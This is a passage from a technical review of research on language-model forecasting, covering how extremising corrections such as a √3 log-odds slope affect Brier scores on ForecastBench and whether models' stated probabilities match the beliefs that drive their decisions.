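Alur and colleagues tested the slope of √3 on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. For each question, o3 searched the news and made a forecast in each of ten separate runs. The average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and scaling lowered this to 0.1076. The median forecast of human superforecasters scored 0.1110.

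The paper reports the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system, in which a supervising model also checks facts and settles disagreements between the runs. That step may account for some of the improvement. But another version scored 0.1085 by averaging the log-odds of the ten forecasts and multiplying the result by √3, which left no role for a supervisor.

The researchers took the slope of √3 from earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining forecasts, to avoid tailoring it to the benchmark. Fitting the scaling to the other ForecastBench questions gave 0.1071, slightly better than the fixed slope. Fitting it to an older set of questions gave 0.1104, worse than the fixed slope but better than no scaling. In this system, then, scaling helped even without the best slope.

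A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same slope to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. Scaling worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The paper does not test whether this small increase could be due to chance, but scaling clearly did not produce a gain like the one with o3.

Scaling also made the forecasts less coherent. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 about each event and its opposite, and measured the squared difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 1. This negation error rose by 61%, from 0.047 to 0.076. A symmetric correction leaves a coherent pair coherent. For example, it turns 30% and 70% into 19% and 81%. But if a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, the same correction turns both into 67%, and the excess grows from 20 points to 34. On other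 tests of coherence, errors in sets of several exclusive outcomes fell by 5%, while violations of the rule that a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one rose by 5%.

Moving the forecasts in the other direction helped a little. Scaling every probability toward zero by the same factor lowered the Brier score to 0.1498. Pulling each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions gave a score of 0.1503. If hedging toward 50% had been the main fault, moving forecasts toward zero should have worsened the forecasts for likely events about as much as it improved those for unlikely ones, unless unlikely events were much more common.

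The wording of the question affected the Brier score more than scaling did. GPT-5.1's forecasts for the opposite events had a Brier score of 0.1765, which differed by 0.025 from the score for the original events, although the underlying outcomes were the same. That difference is ten times the harm from scaling, and no correction that ignores the wording can remove it.

A third approach fits the correction to past outcomes and lets it differ between kinds of question. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions from four prediction platforms and five data sources. Many questions had several resolution dates, which gave 791 outcomes. One version of the correction fitted a single slope and shift to all the outcomes. The other kept a common slope but added a separate shift for each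 source, with a penalty that kept these extra shifts small.

In an early version of the paper, both corrections seemed to help the full system. Its score on a 100-point index rose from 81.0 to 83.1 with the single line and to 83.5 with separate shifts. For a simpler system without search or tools, the single line lowered the score from 74.7 to 74.5, while separate shifts raised it to 78.2. Murphy explains that the single line moved extreme forecasts toward the middle even when they had been right, such as near-zero chances for events that almost never happen.

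That index is a poor test of calibration, however, because exaggerated forecasts can score higher than accurate ones. It subtracted the average unsquared distance between forecast and outcome from a perfect score of 100. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 58 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 70. A correction that moved forecasts toward 0% or 100% could therefore raise the index while making the probabilities less accurate.

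The current version of the paper bases the index on squared error. Murphy also warns in this version that the calibration results may be optimistic, because the line could be fitted using data from the same question at another date, and that the results do not show how well the correction would work on unseen questions.

### Why the same slope helped and harmed

The researchers scaled different forecasts in the two tests of √3. Yuan and colleagues' appendix describes theirs as ensemble means, but the unscaled score of 0.1517 is from a single run. The table of Brier scores shows the gap this leaves in each study.

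| Forecast | o3, Alur and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 | 0.1517 |
| One run, scaled by √3 | not reported | 0.1542 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |
| Average of ten runs, scaled by √3 | 0.1076 | not reported |

Scaling helped an average but failed on a single run, as one would expect from noisy reports. Near 50%, a slope of √3 multiplies any random error in a forecast by 1.73, which triples its variance. An average of ten runs has much less random error to multiply. The runs may also have found different news, and differences in evidence are the standard reason for extremising an average.

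Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the variance between runs from the Brier score. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies that its forecasts for the same question typically varied by about 10.5 percentage points around their mean. The corresponding figure for o3 is about 7 points. Much of the incoherence was also random. Averaging ten runs cut GPT-5.1's negation error by 76%, which suggests that about 85% of the error in single runs came from variation between runs.

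Noise on this scale could plausibly cancel the benefit of scaling. If the variance between runs, in log-odds, is 30% of the variance in the underlying forecasts, and the best slope for a ten-run average is √3, then the best slope for a single run is about 1.37. Using √3 on a single run would overshoot that slope by about as much as leaving the run unscaled, at a slope of 1, would undershoot it. The 30% is an assumption, but under it both results could be right even if the two models hedged equally. Scaling GPT-5.1's ten-run average would test this directly.

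Differences between the questions could also explain the conflict. Both studies used ForecastBench, but Alur and colleagues' questions date from July 2024 and Yuan and colleagues' from May to July 2026. Yuan and colleagues also gave their 243 market questions the same total weight as their 1,344 data questions. The market forecasts were much less coherent, with a negation error of 0.077 compared with 0.016 for the data forecasts, so the noisiest forecasts had a large influence on the result.

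The right slope also depends on the kind of question. According to the base rates Murphy lists, share prices in ForecastBench were higher at the later date in 58% of cases. A forecast of 58% for every share is then calibrated, and scaling would raise it to 64%, adding 0.003 to the Brier score. Tenfold spikes in armed conflict almost never happened. Scaling a model's 3% forecast of such a spike to 0.2% is an improvement, but it lowers the Brier score by only about 0.0009. A correction that works well on near-certain questions can therefore worsen the overall score on a benchmark with many near-random ones.

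Murphy reports that forecasts were overconfident on Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on DBnomics, a database of international statistics. But in Murphy's standard set-up, a simple statistical method produced the DBnomics forecasts without using the language model, so the underconfidence there may not come from the model. The difference between the two sources is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model's distortion changes with the question.

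The remaining difference is between the models themselves, and GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. The prompt probably doesn't explain why scaling failed. It included a statement that the score penalises overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and made extremising more useful. But it also included a request for a well-calibrated forecast, and perhaps GPT-5.1 provided one.

### A correction that works does not identify the cause

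Platt scaling needs only a stable relationship between forecasts and outcomes, so it works equally well whether a model hedges because its internal signals are noisy, because it copies cautious human writing, or because its training rewarded caution. In the swimming record example, o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was deliberately lowering its forecast. A slope above 1 would partly reverse that adjustment, even though noise did not cause it.

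Human forecasters needed almost the same correction. Alur and colleagues found that a slope of 1.72 worked best for the superforecasters' median forecasts, compared with √3 (about 1.73) for the fixed correction. A language model's training can't explain the superforecasters' slope, so a slope of this size is not a sign of that training. Combining evidence from several forecasters could produce it in both cases.

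One effect of noise is to pull an average of probabilities toward 0.5, but this effect seems too small to explain the gain with o3. Averaging log-odds should largely remove it, yet averaging log-odds before scaling scored 0.1085, almost as good as the 0.1076 from averaging probabilities. Before any scaling, the median of the ten forecasts, which this effect does not change, scored 0.1138, almost the same as the mean.

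Under the noisy-encoding theory, an agent whose prior fits the events is already calibrated, so recalibration would not help it. If recalibration does help, either the agent's prior does not fit the events or something other than Bayesian decoding is affecting its stated probabilities.

A better test would vary how much evidence the model has and check whether the best slope changes. A model that relies on a badly fitting prior should rely on it more when it has less evidence, and so should need a different correction. Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without access to news, but they left out Platt scaling in those runs to isolate the effect of search.

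## Whether the stated number matches the belief that guides decisions

Recalibration needs only outcomes, but inversion also needs a better estimate behind the stated probability and a regular relation between the two. If the engineer's model treats the pump's chance as 2% but writes 10%, something other than its answer should reveal the 2%, most obviously its decisions.

Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs* that we can usefully attribute beliefs to a model if its behaviour is coherent enough that an observer can predict some of its responses from others. On this view, a model's belief is the quantity that best explains its behaviour, regardless of its activations. Wilder also co-authored the two studies that most directly test whether stated probabilities match such a belief.

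### What decisions add to the stated number

Suppose a model gives each of 200 pumps a 10% chance of failing and recommends insuring half of them. If 15% of the pumps it recommends insuring fail and only 5% of the others do, the model must have based its recommendations on information about the pumps that the stated 10% leaves out.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal test of whether a model's stated probabilities are the beliefs that guide its decisions. If they are, then among cases with the same stated probability, knowing the decision should not help predict the outcome. Also, as the stated probability rises, decisions should shift toward the actions that are worth more if the event happens. The paper proves that an agent with exactly the stated beliefs, pursuing some goal with some randomness, could have produced the data if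 and only if both conditions hold. The test does not require knowing the agent's goal.

They applied it to four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the other cases came from models built by an expert in pediatric medicine. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The language model gave a probability for the condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

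A mutual-information test rejected the first condition in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the size of the violations, the researchers predicted who had the condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks. It also shows the root-mean-square change in the stated probability when the researchers told the model in the prompt that it would be scored by squared error.

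| Model | Reduction in error from adding the decision | 95% interval | Change in stated probability with new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 9 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 11 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 22 points |

These averages combine tasks with very different results. Adding the decision reduced the error by 16% for heart disease but by only 2% for fever. In half of the 16 combinations, the interval for the reduction was not entirely above zero, so the violations were often too small to improve predictions reliably.

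The second condition held more often than the first. Decisions clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability changed in nine combinations, and the results for six others were compatible with a weaker version of the condition. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it, by a small margin.

### Why a weighting curve would pass this test

None of these violations is evidence of a weighting curve. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent with prospect theory's weighting function would still meet the first condition, because its decisions would depend on its belief alone. An agent whose curve distorts only its reports would also meet the condition. With a log-odds slope of 0.6, a model would report a belief of 5% as 14.6% and a belief of 15% as 26.1%. Each report corresponds to exactly one belief, so it carries the same information as the belief.

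Rounding, by contrast, fails the test. If a model reports beliefs of 5% and 15% both as 10%, but insures only the pumps for which its belief is 15%, its decisions depend on a difference that is missing from its reports. Random error in the reports has the same effect.

Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the outcomes. The first condition still failed in all 16 combinations, and the measured violation grew in 15 of them. They correctly conclude that recalibration with a rising curve cannot repair this fault. A step function can also increase the violation by merging different reports into one value, which may explain some of the growth.

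The violations do not establish that the models hid a better belief either. The probability and the decision came from separate conversations, and a model may have reached a different estimate in each. The decision would then add information even if it and the stated probability each perfectly reflected the estimate behind them. Repeated reports for the same patient had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 percentage points, so the two estimates could easily have differed. Averaging the five reports before running the test would show how much of the violation comes from this variation.

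Variation between runs probably doesn't explain why Llama did so much worse, because its repeated reports varied about as much as the other models' did. Its sensitivity to wording may explain it. Llama's numbers changed far more with the wording of the prompt than the other models' did, and a request for a diagnosis is worded differently from a request for a probability.

A well-calibrated model may still make decisions that don't follow its stated probabilities. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal and colleagues (2025) found inconsistencies between beliefs and actions even in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task.

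### One belief behind sixteen answers

If single reports are noisy, many answers about the same case should reveal the belief better than one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single latent belief could explain 16 different answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, from survey data
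- whether a given player is the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, where players with hidden roles try to identify each other
- whether one version of a social science survey experiment will produce a higher average response than another

For each case, the model gave its probability as a number, as one of five ranges, and as one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 prompts asked for decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four probability thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) in three ways each. For the 5% threshold, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was at least 5%. Another offered a bet that gains 19 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it does not. The third described a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A decision-maker who maximises the average payoff should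 act above 5% in all three.

Smolin and Wilder's noise model gives each case a latent belief z between 0 and 1. The reported number q follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

q ~ Beta(zk, (1 − z)k)

Its mean is z and its variance is z(1 − z)/(k + 1), so a larger precision k means less scatter. With k = 50, reports of a 10% belief have a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, and reports of a 50% belief have one of 7.0 points. For each type of decision, the log-odds of acting are a rising straight line in the log-odds of z:

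logit Pr(act) = α + β · logit(z)

The fitted threshold for a decision is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β. The researchers estimated the parameters and the distribution of z from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

Suppose, for example, that the model's belief about a pump is either 2% or 10%, equally often, and k = 50. A report of 5% is about 1.5 times as likely if the belief is 10%, so the estimate of z is 6.8%. Suppose the model then declines a policy that is worth buying if the probability is above 5%. If it would decline 90% of the time when its belief is 2% and 10% of the time when its belief is 10%, the refusal lowers the estimate to 3.1%.

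For the strongest of the nine models, the researchers could accurately predict decisions from reports, and reports from decisions. The predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance is 50%, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate when tested on a domain, or a way of presenting the threshold, that the researchers had left out of the fit. Weaker models were much less predictable.

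For the best models, the single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference, counting only ranking accuracy above chance (50%). For example, if all the other answers together rank 95% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ranks 91% correctly, the ratio is 0.41/0.45, or 91%. So asking a strong model 15 more questions tells a user little more about what the model will do.

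Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two latent quantities, in which the reported number depended on one and the decisions could depend on both. If the language models based their decisions on an estimate unrelated to the one they reported, this version should have predicted better than the version with one quantity, but the two performed nearly identically in all 27 combinations of model and domain.

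### How much the reasoning contributes

A model's belief about a case can differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in words about 30 cases from each domain, without asking for a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities reported for the same case.

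That half of the variation arose before the model was asked for a number, so it is mostly early noise. The other half is not purely late noise, because the request for a probability also told the model to reason before answering. Reasoning may therefore account for more of the variation, and the choice of digits for less, than an even split suggests.

In another experiment, they collected all 16 answers after each passage. Answers that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages. So an engineer who wants to predict what one running instance will do should ask that instance, while one who wants a better estimate of the pump's chance of failing should average over several.

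### What the noise model cannot detect

The beta model sets the average report equal to z. If a model's reports are distorted, z simply takes on the distortion.

Suppose a model has a belief b, and its reports average w(b), where w is a straight line in log-odds with slope g and shift c. The fitted z is then w(b), so

logit(z) = g · logit(b) + c

Suppose also that the model correctly applies an instructed threshold τ to b, so its log-odds of acting are s · [logit(b) − logit(τ)], where s measures how decisive it is. Written in terms of z, this becomes

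(s/g) · [logit(z) − (g · logit(τ) + c)]

This is again a straight line in logit(z), which the fit already assumes, so every positive slope g and every shift c fit the decisions equally well. The figure of over 90% is also consistent with a curve, because a rising curve leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. High predictive performance shows that the stated number contains the belief, though possibly on a different scale.

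Smolin and Wilder chose the anchor to give z the scale of a probability. They also suggest that weaker models' beliefs may not take the form of probabilities, even when those beliefs guide decisions consistently.

### Reading the curve from decision thresholds

The last formula can also be used to detect the curve. The term g · logit(τ) + c is the log-odds of w(τ), so if a model acts when its belief passes 5% but reports w(belief), the fitted threshold on the report scale is w(5%). Comparing each instructed threshold with its fitted threshold gives one point on the curve, and doesn't require knowing the true chance of any event.

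The table shows the fitted thresholds that four kinds of report would produce.

| Instructed threshold | No distortion | Inverse S: slope 0.6 | Upward shift: c = 1.21 | Shrinkage: 0.8p + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 21.1% | 27.1% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 30.3% | 45.6% | 26.0% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 36.7% |

At 5%, the three distortions are almost impossible to tell apart. At 33.3%, the upward shift is easy to distinguish from the other two, but the inverse S and shrinkage still differ by only 3 points. All four thresholds are below 50%, so they cannot be used to test whether a model understates large probabilities.

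Smolin and Wilder plotted fitted against instructed thresholds for a weak model (Gemma 3 4B), a stronger one (Qwen3 32B) and one of the strongest (GPT-5.6 Terra). The fitted thresholds were closest to the instructed ones for Terra and furthest from them for Gemma. In the strongest models, changing whether the prompt gave a threshold, error costs or a bet also made little difference. These results make a strongly curved relationship between the belief that guides the strongest models' decisions and the number they report unlikely.

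The weaker models' thresholds did depend on how the prompt presented the decision, and were often higher for bets. A reporting curve cannot explain that difference, because w(5%) is the same however the prompt presents the 5%. At most, it could explain the error common to all three presentations.

Risk aversion, which Smolin and Wilder also mention, is a more ordinary explanation for the bets. If a model weights a lost point three times as heavily as a gained one, it should accept the 19-to-1 bet only at probabilities above 3/22, or 13.6%. This raises every threshold by log 3, or 1.10, in log-odds, exactly as an upward shift of that size in the reports would. An analyst who had only the bets could easily mistake risk aversion for inflated probabilities. Prompts that state the threshold directly avoid this problem.

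Another objection is that a model may not follow the instruction. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to answer a trivia question only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. With the wording the researchers used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. It is more likely that Gemma mostly ignored the threshold in the original wording than that it had an enormous weighting distortion that a paraphrase could remove.

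Their design has an advantage here because its thresholds cover the whole range. They describe the threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or decline as a linear function of its confidence, with a scale and a shift. If a model compares its confidence directly with the instructed threshold, the scale should be 1 and the shift 0. Their main confidence measure came from token probabilities, but an analyst could use stated confidence in the same way and check whether the relationship curves at high confidence.

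Estimating thresholds takes many decisions near the point of indifference, but using token probabilities can reduce the number of runs needed. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* proves that an option's average token probability at the moment of choice equals the share of runs in which the model chooses it. In the diaper experiment with GPT-4o, token probabilities varied much less than choices, so using them would give the same precision with about one twenty-fourth as many runs. They don't reduce the number of runs needed if the model's reasoning settles the choice before it writes the answer.

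### When decisions and reports share a curve

The threshold test detects a weighting curve only if the curve distorts the model's reports but not its decisions. Suppose the evidence supports 2%, but the model arrives at 10% and uses that number for both. It will report 10%, and it will buy insurance when instructed to buy above 5%. Its fitted thresholds will match the instructed ones, so the test will show no distortion.

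This could easily happen in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, because every prompt told the model to reason before answering. A capable model told to act if the probability is above 5% may write down an estimate and compare it with 5%. The decision then depends on a stated probability, so any distortion in stating probabilities affects both the decision and the reported number. The good results for GPT-5.6 Terra are therefore compatible with a distortion that arises before or during the reasoning. Asking for only the decision, with reasoning off, would make the model less likely to decide from a written estimate, but it might also make the model worse at applying the threshold.

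### A distorted report or a distorted belief

The engineer's 10% could be a distorted report of a sound belief, or an accurate report of a belief that is itself too high. Inverting a reporting curve makes sense only in the first case. In the second, recalibration can still help, but the model has no better estimate guiding its decisions.

Some evidence suggests that models' stated probabilities distort their internal beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' beliefs about hidden information in games were more accurate when read from their activations than when stated. Kumaran and colleagues' study of abstention also supports this view. Stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, but activations just before the answer contained information missing from both. Steering Gemma's internal confidence signal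 changed the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%, so the signal plays a causal role in the decision.

Yamin and colleagues raise an objection to using activations as evidence. Researchers often train the tool that reads a belief from activations on the correct answers, so its readings may partly reflect that training. The model may also never use the information the tool finds. The study of games compared its readings with those of a similar predictor trained on the raw game information, which weakens the objection. Missing information is also a different problem from a curved distortion, and inverting the curve cannot restore it.

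Other evidence suggests that the belief itself is inaccurate. If strong models had a much better estimate than the one they state, their decisions should reflect it. Smolin and Wilder checked whether decisions carried information about the actual outcome beyond the inferred belief, which would count as a violation. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% relative to how common the outcome was. This test is less strict than Yamin and colleagues', because the inferred belief draws on all 16 answers, including the decision itself. Still, both studies found only a little extra information in the strongest models' decisions.

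*LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that models often did better on later tasks when they updated their beliefs with a learned heuristic than when they used exact Bayesian updates. It concludes that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, since exact updating would be best if the picture were right. This is some evidence that the underlying beliefs are faulty, but if the exact updates start from probabilities that the model states, distortions in those statements would make the updates wrong even if the beliefs were sound.

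On balance, the second reading fits strong models better. Their reports predict their decisions, their decision thresholds are close to the instructed ones, and their decisions provide little information beyond what is in the reports. When such a model is miscalibrated, its decisions will probably share the error. A distorted report is more plausible in weaker models, but their stated numbers also depend more on wording and predict their decisions less well, so a fixed curve would describe the distortion poorly.

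An analyst could use outcomes to settle the question by collecting the cases where a model is equally likely to act or not under a 5% threshold, then checking the average stated probability and how often the event happened in those cases. The table uses a slope of 0.6 for both kinds of distortion.

| | Average stated probability | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sound belief, faithful report | 5% | 5% |
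| Sound belief, distorted report | 14.6% | 5% |
| Distorted belief, faithful report | 5% | 0.7% |

Smolin and Wilder's data include the stated probabilities, the decisions and the outcomes, so they would allow this comparison for kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments. A few hundred cases near the threshold would be enough to distinguish 5% from 0.7%. But for a chance as small as the pump's 2%, the lowest threshold would have to be below 5%.
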